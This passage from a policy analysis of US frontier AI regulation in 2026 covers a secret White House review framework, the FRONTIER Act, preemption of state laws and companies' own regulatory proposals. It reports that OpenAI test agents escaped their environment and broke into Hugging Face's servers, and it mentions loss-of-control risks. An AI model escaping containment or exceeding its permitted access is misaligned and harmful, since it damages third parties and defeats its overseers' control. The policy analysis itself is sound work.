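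The framework ordered on June 2 was supposed to be that process. The White House said on August 3 that it had finished the framework on time but would not publish it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had already commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). On August 4, officials explained the framework to a wider group that included Meta and Nvidia, and the companies present agreed to it, Fortune (2026) reported.

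Most of what outsiders know about the framework's contents comes from people briefed at those meetings. They told Axios (*Inside Trump's AI framework*, 2026) that it covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either term. Open models, which anyone can download, are exempt. During the 30-day review, the government is to keep the model in a high-security environment and log everyone who uses it. Officials from several agencies take part in the review, so no single office is responsible for the outcome.

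Protect Democracy asked four agencies for the text of the framework on August 7 and sued them on September 1. It wants the terms, the participants and the criteria for choosing trusted partners, but not the classified benchmarks. In September a coalition of groups from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported that open-source developers had largely missed the preview. The White House had still not released the framework in mid-October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what remained unknown, including which models the framework covers.

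### After the attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Some 700 agents took part in the attack. In late August, OpenAI published a 37-page report on what had gone wrong. METR and Redwood Research, two independent evaluators that OpenAI had invited, published their own analysis the same day. The public therefore learned what had happened from the company and investigators it had chosen, about six weeks after the event. Nextgov reported in September that OpenAI agents had also accessed Census Bureau and SEC data and tried to hack an Education Department website.

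The federal government then responded publicly with the voluntary accord of September 29, which Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed but Microsoft and Amazon did not. It calls for independent audits and internal controls. Duball's headline, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, calls the accord morally binding, meaning that nobody can enforce it.

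The accord originally had no deadlines, but the White House announced some after a meeting on December 3. By December 31, each company is to form a team to monitor model safety, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to have an independent board committee review compliance. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The companies also hire the auditors themselves, as Facebook did under its 2012 privacy order.

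The administration's new task force on AI adopted its charter on October 15 and has 120 days, until about mid-February, to recommend how the government should handle the technology. Gold (2026), in *White House's AI task force gets to work*, reports that the task force asked the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology to study AI risks, including "model control and accountability". Zuckerberg and Huang, whose companies signed the accord, have both sat on that council. They know the subject, but the task force has in effect asked some company leaders how accountable their own companies should be.

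California sued OpenAI on November 16, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported. The state has to prove this, and OpenAI can contest the evidence and appeal, so a decision could take years. Unlike the accord, a lawsuit can force a company to hand over internal documents and pay for harm it has caused. The accord, however, applies to six developers and may change how they work within weeks, even if California's case fails.

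### Licensing without a licensing law

Conner argues that these steps amount to de facto licensing, in which the government controls releases through pressure and other legal powers without a licensing statute. In his account, every developer learned from the shutdown of Anthropic's models what might happen if it did not cooperate. The administration now decides what standard a model must meet, who may use it early and when everyone else may have it.

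In his most vivid example, which is hypothetical, officials secretly make the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and refuse the Democratic National Committee. There is no sign that anyone has done this, but he objects that neither voters nor the courts would find out if it happened. He accepts some government control over releases, and he grants that another administration might legitimately have acted against Mythos.

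"Licensing" may overstate what outsiders can observe. The public record contains one forced withdrawal and one release that a developer delayed on request, both within a single month and before the framework existed. No company is publicly known to have tried to release a covered model while ignoring the framework, so whether one could is an open question. But the legal letter of June 12 is a precedent, and a sensible developer will assume that the Commerce Department could send another.

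*AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* argues that the White House and the leading developers both gain from an arrangement built on discretion. In its account, the White House gains control of early access to the best models and can reward allies with it. The leading developers help choose the trusted partners and write the rules, and can invoke the government's authority as they do so. Smaller companies have to seek favour. The law firm A&O Shearman was already advising clients to approach agencies early and position themselves for trusted-partner status, although the order contains no criteria for it.

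The administration argues that it can adapt to a fast-moving technology without slowing it down. White House spokeswoman Liz Huston called the order a "common-sense approach" to balancing innovation and security. The argument has some merit. Anthropic announced Mythos in April, and by early August the government had a review process that the leading developers had accepted. By contrast, the Kids Online Safety Act was then in its fifth year in Congress. Informal controls are also easy to relax, as Anthropic found when it got its models back after 18 days.

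Officials have good reasons to keep the benchmark secret, since a published test would help developers train models to pass it and might give attackers ideas. Those reasons do not apply to the list of participants or the terms on which they take part. A White House official told Axios that "just because things are unclassified", the administration did not have to broadcast them. Brad Carson of Public First, who also heads the advocacy group ARI, objected that rules can only restrain companies if outsiders know what they are. Anthropic, Public First's main funder, is one of the companies that have seen the rules.

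### Capture, favouritism or retaliation

In the first half of 2026 officials blacklisted one leading developer, took its best models off the market and held back another's flagship release. This doesn't fit a simple theory of capture, which predicts that officials will leave the biggest companies alone or shield them from competition. The administration's framework put only closed models under review and, by Axios' account, expressly protected open models after release. That doesn't fit Stigler's ideas about barriers to entry very well either, since companies that sell closed models should want curbs on free ones.

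The weakening of the executive order in May is the most likely case of capture. Policy moved towards the industry's position within two weeks, after people from the industry asked for the change. Sacks, who reportedly did the most to bring it about, still held hundreds of technology investments the previous autumn. This comes close to meeting the second and third parts of Carpenter and Moss's standard. However, the account of his role comes from an unnamed source, and Axios also reports that Trump was not keen on the earlier draft.

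It is harder to show that the change hurt the public. Developers release new models every few weeks or months, so a company that waited 90 days for each review might have had its next model ready before the last one was out. The wait would also have kept a tool for finding software flaws from the people trying to fix them. If courts would have struck down a mandatory review because no statute authorized it, the industry may have talked the president out of something he could not lawfully do. Anyone who thinks 30 days is too short to find a dangerous capability will weigh this differently, and nobody has published evidence on how long a good review takes.

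Favouritism is a more serious possibility. Anthropic had quarrelled with the administration and was paying for campaigns in favour of stricter AI rules, while OpenAI's president was a major donor to a pro-Trump super PAC. Anthropic got 90 minutes' notice of a complete shutdown, whereas OpenAI discussed its launch with officials beforehand and was able to start with a limited release. OpenAI's agents later broke into another company's servers, which seems much worse than a disputed weakness in Fable's safeguards, but no comparable order against OpenAI has become public.

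Each difference could have an innocent explanation. Fable was already in public use when the warning reached officials, so there was no launch to postpone. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were in internal tests, so OpenAI had released no product for the government to recall. Officials also restored Anthropic's access fairly quickly, consulted it on the framework and invited it to sign the accord, which they would probably not have done if they had only wanted to punish it. Two companies in different circumstances are too few to show whether these explanations are right. If officials had published their criteria, outsiders could at least check whether they had applied the same ones to both companies.

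Retaliation, if that is what happened, is nearly the opposite of capture. It is closer to McChesney's account of politicians who threaten a company's earnings and wait for it to respond. But such threats can make capture more likely, because a developer whose release depends on an official's goodwill has a strong reason to spend money on it. Keeping a framework unpublished adds to the risk because it leaves Congress less informed, and Laffont and Tirole thought officials could sell favors to companies when Congress knew less than they did.

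### The record on the six tests

| Test | Result | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Legal authority | Weak | The review depends on consent, and the export-control letter depended on a reading of the law that contradicts the Commerce Department's own past advice |
| Access to information | Fair | Officials can see unreleased closed models, but only if the developer agrees |
| Expertise | Uneven | The NSA knows hacking well, but its benchmark does not cover biological risks or loss of control |
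| Independence | Poor | Everyone who takes part in a review answers to the president, and nobody has a duty to publish the findings |
| Speed | Good | The Commerce Department stopped two models within hours |
| Consequences | Erratic | Anthropic lost its best products for 18 days over a disputed flaw, while the known federal response to the Hugging Face attack was a voluntary accord |

The good mark for speed and the poor ones for authority and independence have the same cause. Lutnick could act in an evening because he did not have to publish his evidence, hear the company's side or convince a judge. A proper procedure could preserve some of that speed. Conner suggests that Congress let the executive branch restrict a model temporarily if it discloses the action and courts can review it. Anthropic asked for something similar on the night it lost its models, saying that the government should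 be able to block unsafe releases, but through a process set out in statute and "grounded in technical facts".

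## What the bills before Congress would require

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the US House of Representatives, would write into law a procedure for stopping a dangerous model. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it on July 23 with two more sponsors from each party, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026).

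The bill began as the frontier AI portions of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a 269-page discussion draft that Obernolte and Trahan released in June. They took seven weeks to turn those portions into a bill, which *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes as very fast for Congress.

### Which companies the FRONTIER Act covers

The bill applies to companies that train a model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. That would take 20,000 chips, each doing a quadrillion operations a second, about two months. The bill sorts these companies into three tiers, and each tier has its own duties plus those of the tiers below it.

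| Tier | Revenue and AI spending over three years | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | No minimum | Publish a report on each new model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | More than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in spending | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire an outside auditor every year; report quarterly on risks from models used internally |
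| Very large | More than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending | Hire a licensed independent verification organization (IVO) |

If a developer promises in its framework to test its models once a year for their ability to help make a pathogen, the auditor checks that the developer ran the test, while the IVO can object that once a year is not often enough. The IVO judges whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion of property, and the model contributes in one of a few listed ways, such as helping to build a weapon or escaping its developer's control.

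This design is hard to explain as an attempt by large developers to keep out small ones. The heaviest duties would fall on the richest companies, and no company would need the government's approval to release a model. But a company enters a higher tier only if it passes both the revenue and the spending thresholds, so a start-up that had spent $12 billion on AI but earned only $40 million would not have to publish a safety framework, however dangerous its models were.

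The bill would probably have applied to the Hugging Face attack, since OpenAI's agents had escaped their test environment and the bill counts loss of control as a critical safety incident. OpenAI would have had to inform officials within three days. Erin Houchin, one of the Republican sponsors, called the attack "exactly the kind of incident that shouldn't stay behind closed doors." But the bill keeps incident reports confidential. They go to the Commerce Department and to any state attorney general who asks for them, and Congress gets anonymized totals once a year, so the public might still have had to wait for the company's own account.

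### Where industry influence could enter

Each very large developer would choose and pay its own IVO. An IVO that reports serious problems could lose the client. Privacy assessments under Facebook's 2012 order had the same weakness.

The bill does give IVOs some reasons to be strict. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would license only organizations that can show they are independent of the industry. An IVO must send each report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time. An IVO loses its licence if models it has verified turn out to be inadequately protected, unless it had identified the problem and recommended a sufficient fix.

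The threat of losing its licence will deter an IVO from writing lenient reports only if they are likely enough to be exposed. Suppose an IVO earns $30 million a year from one developer and $90 million from all its clients, and an honest but harsh report adds 20 percentage points to its risk of losing that developer. The harsh report would cost it an expected $6 million. If a lenient report had a 5 percent chance of being exposed and costing the IVO its licence, the expected loss would be only $4.5 million, so the IVO would do better to be lenient. A 10 percent chance would raise that loss to $9 million, enough to reverse the incentive. The Under Secretary could make exposure more likely by ordering extra assessments to check an IVO's findings, which the bill allows at any time.

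The bill's rules on payment are weaker for IVOs than for ordinary auditors. It forbids a developer and its auditor to hold a financial interest in each other, and forbids pay that depends on the audit's results, but it leaves such matters to the Under Secretary's regulations for IVOs. *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter from the AI Evaluator Forum signed by more than 100 people, would also rule out evaluators that have other significant business with developers. It asks companies to use several evaluators, whereas the bill requires one. The bill also protects IVOs from nearly all lawsuits if a catastrophe occurs, so victims would have little chance of holding a merely careless IVO liable.

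Much therefore depends on the Under Secretary, whom the Secretary of Commerce would appoint without Senate confirmation. The official who runs export controls in the same department does need to be confirmed. A confirmation hearing would let senators ask a nominee about ties to developers, although senators who receive money from the industry might not ask. The bill adds no rules about where the Under Secretary may work before or after holding the office. It also lets the Under Secretary raise the thresholds for coverage but not lower them, so a company just above a threshold could lobby to have it raised, while a safety group could not get the Under Secretary to lower it.

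The office might also be too weak to resist pressure. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, another LessWrong post, points out that the position exists only in the bill's list of definitions. The June draft authorized $100 million a year for three years and let the government pay technical experts above the normal civil service scale. The July bill does neither and does not mention CAISI, the existing testing centre. There is no evidence that companies asked for these cuts. The sponsors may simply have wanted a shorter bill that could pass sooner.

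Developers could redact published reports to protect trade secrets, security or their methods of preventing risk, but they would have to justify each redaction. The Under Secretary could review disputed redactions in an IVO's report, though only federal officials and participating state attorneys general could request a review. The bill would also exempt IVO reports held by the Under Secretary from the Freedom of Information Act, the law that Protect Democracy is using to seek the White House's review framework.

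The FRONTIER Act would give employees little protection. Any member of the public could confidentially report a critical safety incident, so an engineer could report the theft of a model's weights. But the bill has no channel for her to report that her employer had misled its IVO, and it would not stop the company from firing her for either report. ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* therefore slightly overstates the problem when it criticizes the bill for giving whistleblowers no way to report violations.

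The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, would report every year on whether IVOs were independent of the industry. This is a useful check because the office does not answer to the Commerce Department. But its first report would be due a year after enactment, when there might be no IVOs operating yet.

### A dangerous finding, day by day

Suppose a company called Tamarack has earned $9 billion and spent $14 billion on AI in three years. Its IVO discovers that a model already on sale will guide a novice through a pathogen-making step that no public source explains. Tamarack's safeguards do not prevent this, and the IVO concludes that the risk is imminent.

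| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | The IVO reaches its conclusion |
| 3 | Deadline for the IVO to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce |
| 5 | The Secretary serves a provisional order suspending the model (the date is an assumption) |
| 8 | Deadline for the Secretary to send Congress the order |
| 15 | Deadline for Tamarack to request a hearing |
| 45 | Deadline for the Secretary's decision, if Tamarack asked on day 15 |
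| 50 | The provisional order lapses, unless a final order has replaced it |
| 140 | A final order issued on day 50 lapses, unless the Secretary renews it |

The Secretary must normally give Tamarack notice and a chance to fix the problem before issuing the provisional order, but can skip this step if the danger is too urgent. The order takes effect as soon as Tamarack receives it. It also covers modified versions of the model and, unless the Secretary decides otherwise, later models trained largely on the model's outputs.

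At the hearing, the Secretary must show Tamarack the information behind the order and prove that adequate evidence supports the order. The Secretary, or a hearing officer the Secretary picks, also decides who wins. The Secretary must support a final order with written findings and publish them with any necessary redactions. Each renewal lasts up to 90 days and requires a new finding based on current facts.

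Tamarack can now sue in the federal district court in Washington, D.C. The judge has to set a schedule within ten days, but the model stays suspended unless the judge decides otherwise. The court would decide whether the order was "arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion" or otherwise unlawful. Judges applying this standard usually accept an agency's reasonable reading of technical evidence, so Tamarack would have to show that the Secretary ignored important facts or reasoned badly. Either side could appeal within 30 days.

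If Tamarack kept selling the model, it could owe up to $10 million per violation per day. Breaking the bill's reporting rules could bring a fine of up to $1 million a day. For a developer with revenue of $68 billion a year, or about $186 million a day, these maximums are roughly 5 percent and 0.5 percent of daily revenue. The smaller fine might not deter such a company by itself. The threat of prison is probably a stronger deterrent against violating emergency orders, since anyone who did so wilfully could face up to ten years.

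This is a much fairer procedure than Anthropic got in June. The bill would also prevent the president or any agency from restricting a frontier model by any other means because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A future Secretary could not send another export-control letter for that reason, but might be able to send one citing foreign espionage.

An official could use a gap in the procedure to punish a company. Courts could not review a provisional order until the Secretary issued a final one, and if the Secretary let the provisional order lapse after 45 days, there would be no final order to challenge. Anthropic's shutdown lasted 18 days, well within that limit. The bill preserves constitutional challenges to the Secretary's powers, but it is unclear whether these include a claim that a particular order was retaliation for criticism. Judges are reluctant to read a statute as barring constitutional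 claims entirely, so a company might still get a hearing.

The opposite danger is that the Secretary does nothing. The IVO has to refer an imminent risk within 72 hours, but the bill sets no deadline for the Secretary to respond and requires no explanation for a refusal. Congress would automatically hear about orders, but not about referrals the Secretary didn't act on. Tamarack's best lobbying strategy would therefore be to ask the Secretary for more time.

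Participating state attorneys general would probably see the referral, which makes it harder to suppress. They could not suspend the model, but they could sue over violations of the bill's reporting and access rules. However, a suit by the US attorney general over the same violations would block or pause theirs. If the federal case ended in a cheap settlement that resolved the matter, the states might have nothing left to pursue. Letting state cases continue alongside the federal one would prevent that.

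### Trahan's revisions

On November 19, Trahan released a summary of an updated bill and promised to release the full text later, according to Targeted News Service. In *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them*, Trahan (2026) describes three changes. Independent evaluators would work inside the largest companies. Developers would report near misses as well as critical safety incidents. The government could order specific fixes, or pause a model, if a developer failed to adequately reduce a catastrophic risk.

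The new power to order fixes closes the biggest gap in the July text. Suppose Tamarack's IVO recommends a better filter, but the danger is not yet imminent. Under the July text, Tamarack has to reply in writing, but it could say that it will wait until next year. The IVO can call this inadequate and the Under Secretary will learn of it, but nobody can order Tamarack to install the filter unless it has also broken its own framework or another rule. Under the revision, officials could order it. Laffont and Tirole's model also supports this kind of graduated restriction.

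Putting evaluators inside companies is riskier. They would see problems that a visiting inspector might miss and depend less on what the company chose to show them. But people who spend every day with a developer's staff may come to share their outlook, like the bank examiner in Kwak's story. Rotating the evaluators could help, but new ones would lack some of the knowledge their predecessors had built up.

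The three changes don't affect who picks and pays the IVO or who appoints the Under Secretary. They also don't address ARI's objection that a company that profits from releasing a risky model still makes the first decision to release it. Trahan does acknowledge that oversight depends on the people and tools behind it.

### Other bills and the new Congress

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025, would require developers of advanced models to take part in an Energy Department testing program before deploying them. According to LegisLetter's *S. 2938*, the bill focuses particularly on systems that could match human thinking in most areas, work independently for long periods and modify themselves to escape control. The testing requirement makes the bill stricter than the FRONTIER Act in one important way. It would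 give officials earlier access and more power to delay a release, which is the power a developer would most want to influence.

Several other bills would reduce regulation. LegisLetter's *AI regulation* lists Representative Michael Baumgartner's American AI Leadership and Uniformity Act, which would override state laws, and Senator Ted Cruz's SANDBOX Act, which would let companies test AI products under relaxed federal rules. Senator Marsha Blackburn's TRUMP AMERICA AI bill would curb state-by-state regulation but also protect children and creators.

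LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) showed no action on the FRONTIER Act in early September beyond its referral to two House committees. After the Hugging Face attack, Suhas Subramanyam, a Democratic sponsor, had hoped that a committee would take up the bill that month and add language on containing models (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*). If Congress does not pass the bill before the new members take their seats in January 2027, the sponsors will have to introduce it again.

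Democrats will then control both chambers. Trahan once thought the bill's safety and transparency requirements were the best she could get from a Republican Congress, but she now calls them "table stakes". Democrats disagree among themselves, however. Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026) reports that in June a leading House Democrat undercut the bipartisan draft while others in the party wanted more sweeping rules. Democrats will also need some Republican votes to get most bills through the Senate, and President Trump can veto whatever passes. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026) expect that the midterms could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight but will not end the patchwork of state laws.

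### The attempts to block state AI laws

In May 2025, the House passed a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws as part of a large tax and spending bill. The ban would have displaced state rules without replacing them with federal ones. Senate Republicans tried to save it by tying it to broadband funding, and Cruz and Blackburn briefly agreed on a five-year version. Blackburn then withdrew her support because she thought it would leave children and artists unprotected. On July 1, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban.

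The White House next tried to put a similar ban into the annual defence bill. After that failed, President Trump signed an executive order on December 11, 2025, telling the attorney general to create an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge state AI laws in court. The task force was to consult David Sacks, among others, about which laws to challenge. The order also told the Commerce Department to list the state laws it considered most burdensome, and states with laws on the list could lose some broadband money.

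An executive order cannot cancel a state law. The task force has to persuade a judge that the law conflicts with a federal statute or the Constitution, and no federal statute covers frontier models. The task force could argue that a state is interfering with interstate commerce, but the Supreme Court made that harder in 2023, when it upheld a California law that restricted the sale of pork, including pork from other states. The order could still discourage states from passing new laws, since defending a law is expensive and losing broadband money would be unpopular.

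Three state laws matter most for frontier developers:

- California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days. It also protects whistleblowers.
- New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that it gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation.
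- Illinois's SB 315 will require annual independent audits from 2028, the first state law to do so, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

The June draft of the federal bill would have overridden state laws on AI model development for three years. Trahan's office said the draft would "federalize" the three frontier laws, but Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) found no difference in the text between federalizing a law and preempting it. The July bill is narrower but has no expiry date. It would stop states from regulating how developers disclose, audit and report catastrophic risks. States could still protect children, regulate how people use AI and set rules for their own purchases.

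The July clause prohibits states from enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on developers. California could argue in court that the obligations in its law are not new, since they were already in force. However, the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* names all three state laws as the clause's targets, and judges might give that some weight.

### One national rule or several

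A developer releases the same model throughout the country, so the strictest large state can in effect set the rule for everyone. Supporters of preemption object that people in Ohio never voted for California's legislators. Federal agencies also have classified knowledge about weapons that a state regulator lacks. And state rules could become hard to combine. Trahan writes that California will soon certify independent evaluators. If Illinois approved different ones, a developer might have to pay to have the same model examined twice.

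The *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025*, a draft statute by former White House adviser Ball, proposes a three-year national "learning period" to avoid a patchwork of precautionary rules. An advantage of a temporary ban on such rules is that Congress would have to revisit it, but companies could spend the three years lobbying for an extension.

The current patchwork of state laws is not very burdensome because the laws are similar. A developer that reports every incident within 72 hours, as New York requires, will also meet California's 15-day deadline. The cost argument is therefore mostly about future state laws. It is still reasonable, but it does not explain why Congress would need to displace existing ones.

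Critics worry that companies want a federal law mainly to avoid state laws, much as a federal rule helped Citibank in the dispute over its late fees. If the companies' influence led to a weak federal law that displaced stronger state laws, the result would be what Carpenter and Moss call corrosive capture.

The 2025 ban would have been a strong candidate for capture, since it offered no federal protection in exchange, but the Senate rejected it almost unanimously, so it shows only attempted influence. The FRONTIER Act is harder to describe as a weak substitute for state law. None of the three state laws gives officials powers comparable to its emergency orders, and its fines can accumulate daily, so a developer that only wanted to escape regulation would probably prefer to be regulated by California.

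The bill would displace state laws before its own requirements took effect. If it became law on July 1, 2027, preemption would begin that day, but large developers would not need a federal safety framework until July 2028. The Under Secretary would have until late December 2027 to write the rules for licensing IVOs. Very large developers would have a year from the first licence to hire one, so if the first licence came in July 2028, they would have until July 2029. Brad Carson, ARI's president, objects to this gap. Congress could close it by keeping each state requirement in force until its federal replacement begins.

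Preemption also makes the public's protection depend on whoever runs the Commerce Department. To use invented numbers, suppose that state laws prevent 40 units of harm, and that a stronger federal law prevents 70 if officials enforce it and none if they don't. With an even chance of enforcement, the federal law prevents an average of 35 units, less than the state laws it replaced. If Congress instead let states keep their laws as a backup, the average would be 55, which is 20 more than under preemption. A single national rule would therefore be worth having only if it saved more than 20 units in duplicated costs or if federal enforcement were much more reliable. Federal policy on frontier models reversed twice between January 2025 and June 2026.

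Trahan's own position reflects this dilemma. In December she praised the state laws as a blueprint and warned how close Congress had come to erasing them, yet the bill she introduced in July would displace them too. She would presumably reply that it replaces them with something better, but that depends on what survives negotiation. If Congress removed the IVOs and emergency orders at the companies' urging but kept the preemption clause, the result would nearly meet Carpenter and Moss's standard for capture, at least for anyone whose main goal is to prevent severe harm.

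## Rules the companies propose and the record of industry self-regulation

Between June and December 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind proposed ways to regulate frontier models, including their own. These plans are more informative than a general call for regulation because they specify who would have to comply and who could stop a release. Readers can then compare how much a rule would change at the company proposing it and at its rivals.

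### OpenAI's blueprint

OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal framework on June 2. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) reprints it with a commentary for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. Under the blueprint, Congress would copy the main requirements of the California, New York and Illinois laws into federal law and then override state laws on the same risks. Large developers would publish safety frameworks and hire an outside auditor every year. Once CAISI had enough staff and equipment, it would evaluate the most capable models before their public release.

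CAISI could recommend changes to a model, but its role would be "not to approve or block deployments". The developer would decide whether to release the model, and would have to publish CAISI's findings and its own response. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. Khan describes this arrangement as closer to a well-funded government testing team than to a gate.

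The deadline rule could matter more than the lack of a veto. Suppose CAISI can evaluate two models at a time, each evaluation takes 30 days, and the deadline is 45 days. If five developers submit models in the same week, CAISI will finish two on time, and the other three can go on sale without a completed evaluation. A company that wanted weaker oversight wouldn't need to change the law, since cutting CAISI's budget would have the same effect. Khan suggests giving CAISI a short extension instead of letting the model through automatically.

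She also points out that there is no agreed way to measure some of the risks the blueprint covers, such as AI speeding up its own development. CAISI would work out the methods with the developers and rely partly on measurements they supply, so companies could influence what counts as dangerous long after Congress passes the law. Khan doubts that private assessors are needed for only about five frontier developers, and thinks government staff might do the job faster and more independently.

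Some of the blueprint's proposals could hurt OpenAI. It supports protection for whistleblowers and opposes "blanket safe harbors" from liability for severe harms. But it doesn't say how careful a developer would have to be to avoid liability, or who could sue, so OpenAI could accept liability in principle and still oppose any particular liability rule later.

### Anthropic's essay and its draft bill

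Eight days after OpenAI's blueprint, Anthropic published a stricter plan. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compared frontier models to aircraft, which the Federal Aviation Administration must certify before they can carry passengers. Qualified outsiders would test every model above a threshold of computing power for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block or withdraw a model if the risks were unacceptable. Amodei also wanted safeguards against political favouritism.

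When the Commerce Department shut down Anthropic's newest models two days later, the company still said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases. This is fairly good evidence that Anthropic was sincere, since it had just lost its best products to a similar power. It is not conclusive, because the procedure Anthropic wanted would also have made another such shutdown harder.

Anthropic's next proposal was weaker. On October 16, Politico published a confidential bill that the company had been circulating in Congress. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), safety advocates considered it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Two differences from Amodei's essay stand out:

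- In June, Amodei wanted any private evaluators to be "authorized and inspected by the government". Under the draft bill, evaluators would need no licence.
- In June, the government could block a model that posed unacceptable risks. Under the draft, it would first have to show a court that a catastrophic risk was imminent.

Suppose an evaluator finds that a model could help a novice make a pathogen, but only with laboratory equipment that won't be cheap for another year. The risk might well be unacceptable, but persuading a judge that it was imminent would be hard. The FRONTIER Act also reserves emergency orders for imminent risks, but it lets the Secretary of Commerce suspend the model first and defend the decision in court afterwards.

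The draft fits three explanations. Anthropic may have wanted judges involved because of what happened to it in June. It may have sought a text that Republicans would support. Or it may have preferred milder rules than its chief executive had called for in public, as Wei and colleagues' interviewees said many AI companies do.

The draft would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic conceded that this wording was "not precise enough" and said it would rewrite it. In November, Amodei (2026) proposed principles for AI legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* and listed steps Anthropic had already taken towards them. The most informative feature of a revised bill would be whether it restores the licences and the broader power to block a model, since those would constrain Anthropic itself.

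Anthropic says it tries to spare small companies and cites the $500 million revenue threshold in the California and New York laws. According to Lawfare, start-ups dispute that such thresholds protect them from higher compliance costs. These costs could, for example, reach them through contracts if a large developer asks the smaller firms that build on its models to help it meet its own obligations.

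### A standards body for AI

On July 14, Google DeepMind chief executive Demis Hassabis proposed a private standards body under federal supervision, modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American stockbrokers. FINRA is a self-regulatory organization, meaning that the industry funds it and it writes and enforces rules for its members.

In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis proposes a body that would choose a set of benchmarks and treat any model that scored high enough as a frontier model, whether open or closed, American or foreign. Developers would at first submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before anyone could offer it in the United States. The body could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers. Industry would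 provide most of the funding, but the board would include independent experts and representatives of open-source developers.

Hassabis told Axios he wanted the body running before the end of the year (*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026). Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, endorsed the idea. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Sam Altman and Elon Musk both called it thoughtful and that even David Sacks saw merit in it. The White House began reviewing a version that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop, in which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) would supervise the body. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio accepted the practical case for starting with voluntary tests but wanted a clear plan for making them mandatory.

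Mark Zuckerberg was less enthusiastic. He discussed the plan with President Trump by phone in mid-August, Politico reported. The Next Web's *Washington's two AI regulator options are both industry-run* (2026) gives two conflicting accounts of the call. A White House official said Zuckerberg opposed the plan. Another source said Trump had placed the call, and that Zuckerberg hadn't asked Trump to change his position but wanted the body's appointees to share the president's light-touch approach.

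If the second account is right, Zuckerberg was trying to influence who would run the regulator before it existed. None of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed in 2024 had seen companies try to shape the structure of oversight. An appointee who dislikes regulation can weaken every decision the body makes, and nobody could detect this by reading the statute.

Zuckerberg argued publicly that delaying a model by even a month would "add significant risk to American leadership" over China. This could be true, but nobody has published an estimate of the harm a month's delay would cause or prevent. Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) reported that Meta instead promised to let its own independent board approve the safety criteria for its releases, but such a board can constrain Meta only as long as Meta keeps it.

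Sacks later preferred something lighter than FINRA, modelled on the film industry's voluntary ratings. Those ratings helped Hollywood avoid government censorship, and they work well enough because a badly rated film does little damage. A warning label would do little to prevent harm from a model that can design a weapon, because the people most interested in the warning might be those who want to build one.

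By September, the three leading developers were planning a standards body without waiting for the government. OpenAI confirmed on September 15 that it was working on one with Anthropic and Google, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). It would be called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, according to Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026). The companies hoped to launch it by early 2027 without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. It would therefore lack the federal supervision that Hassabis had proposed two months earlier.

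### Antitrust relief and limits on capability

In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for developers to improve their models more slowly so that safety work could catch up. Amodei offered outside evaluators desks, badges and laptops at Anthropic so that they could verify what the company was doing. Within a day, Altman committed OpenAI to the same arrangement.

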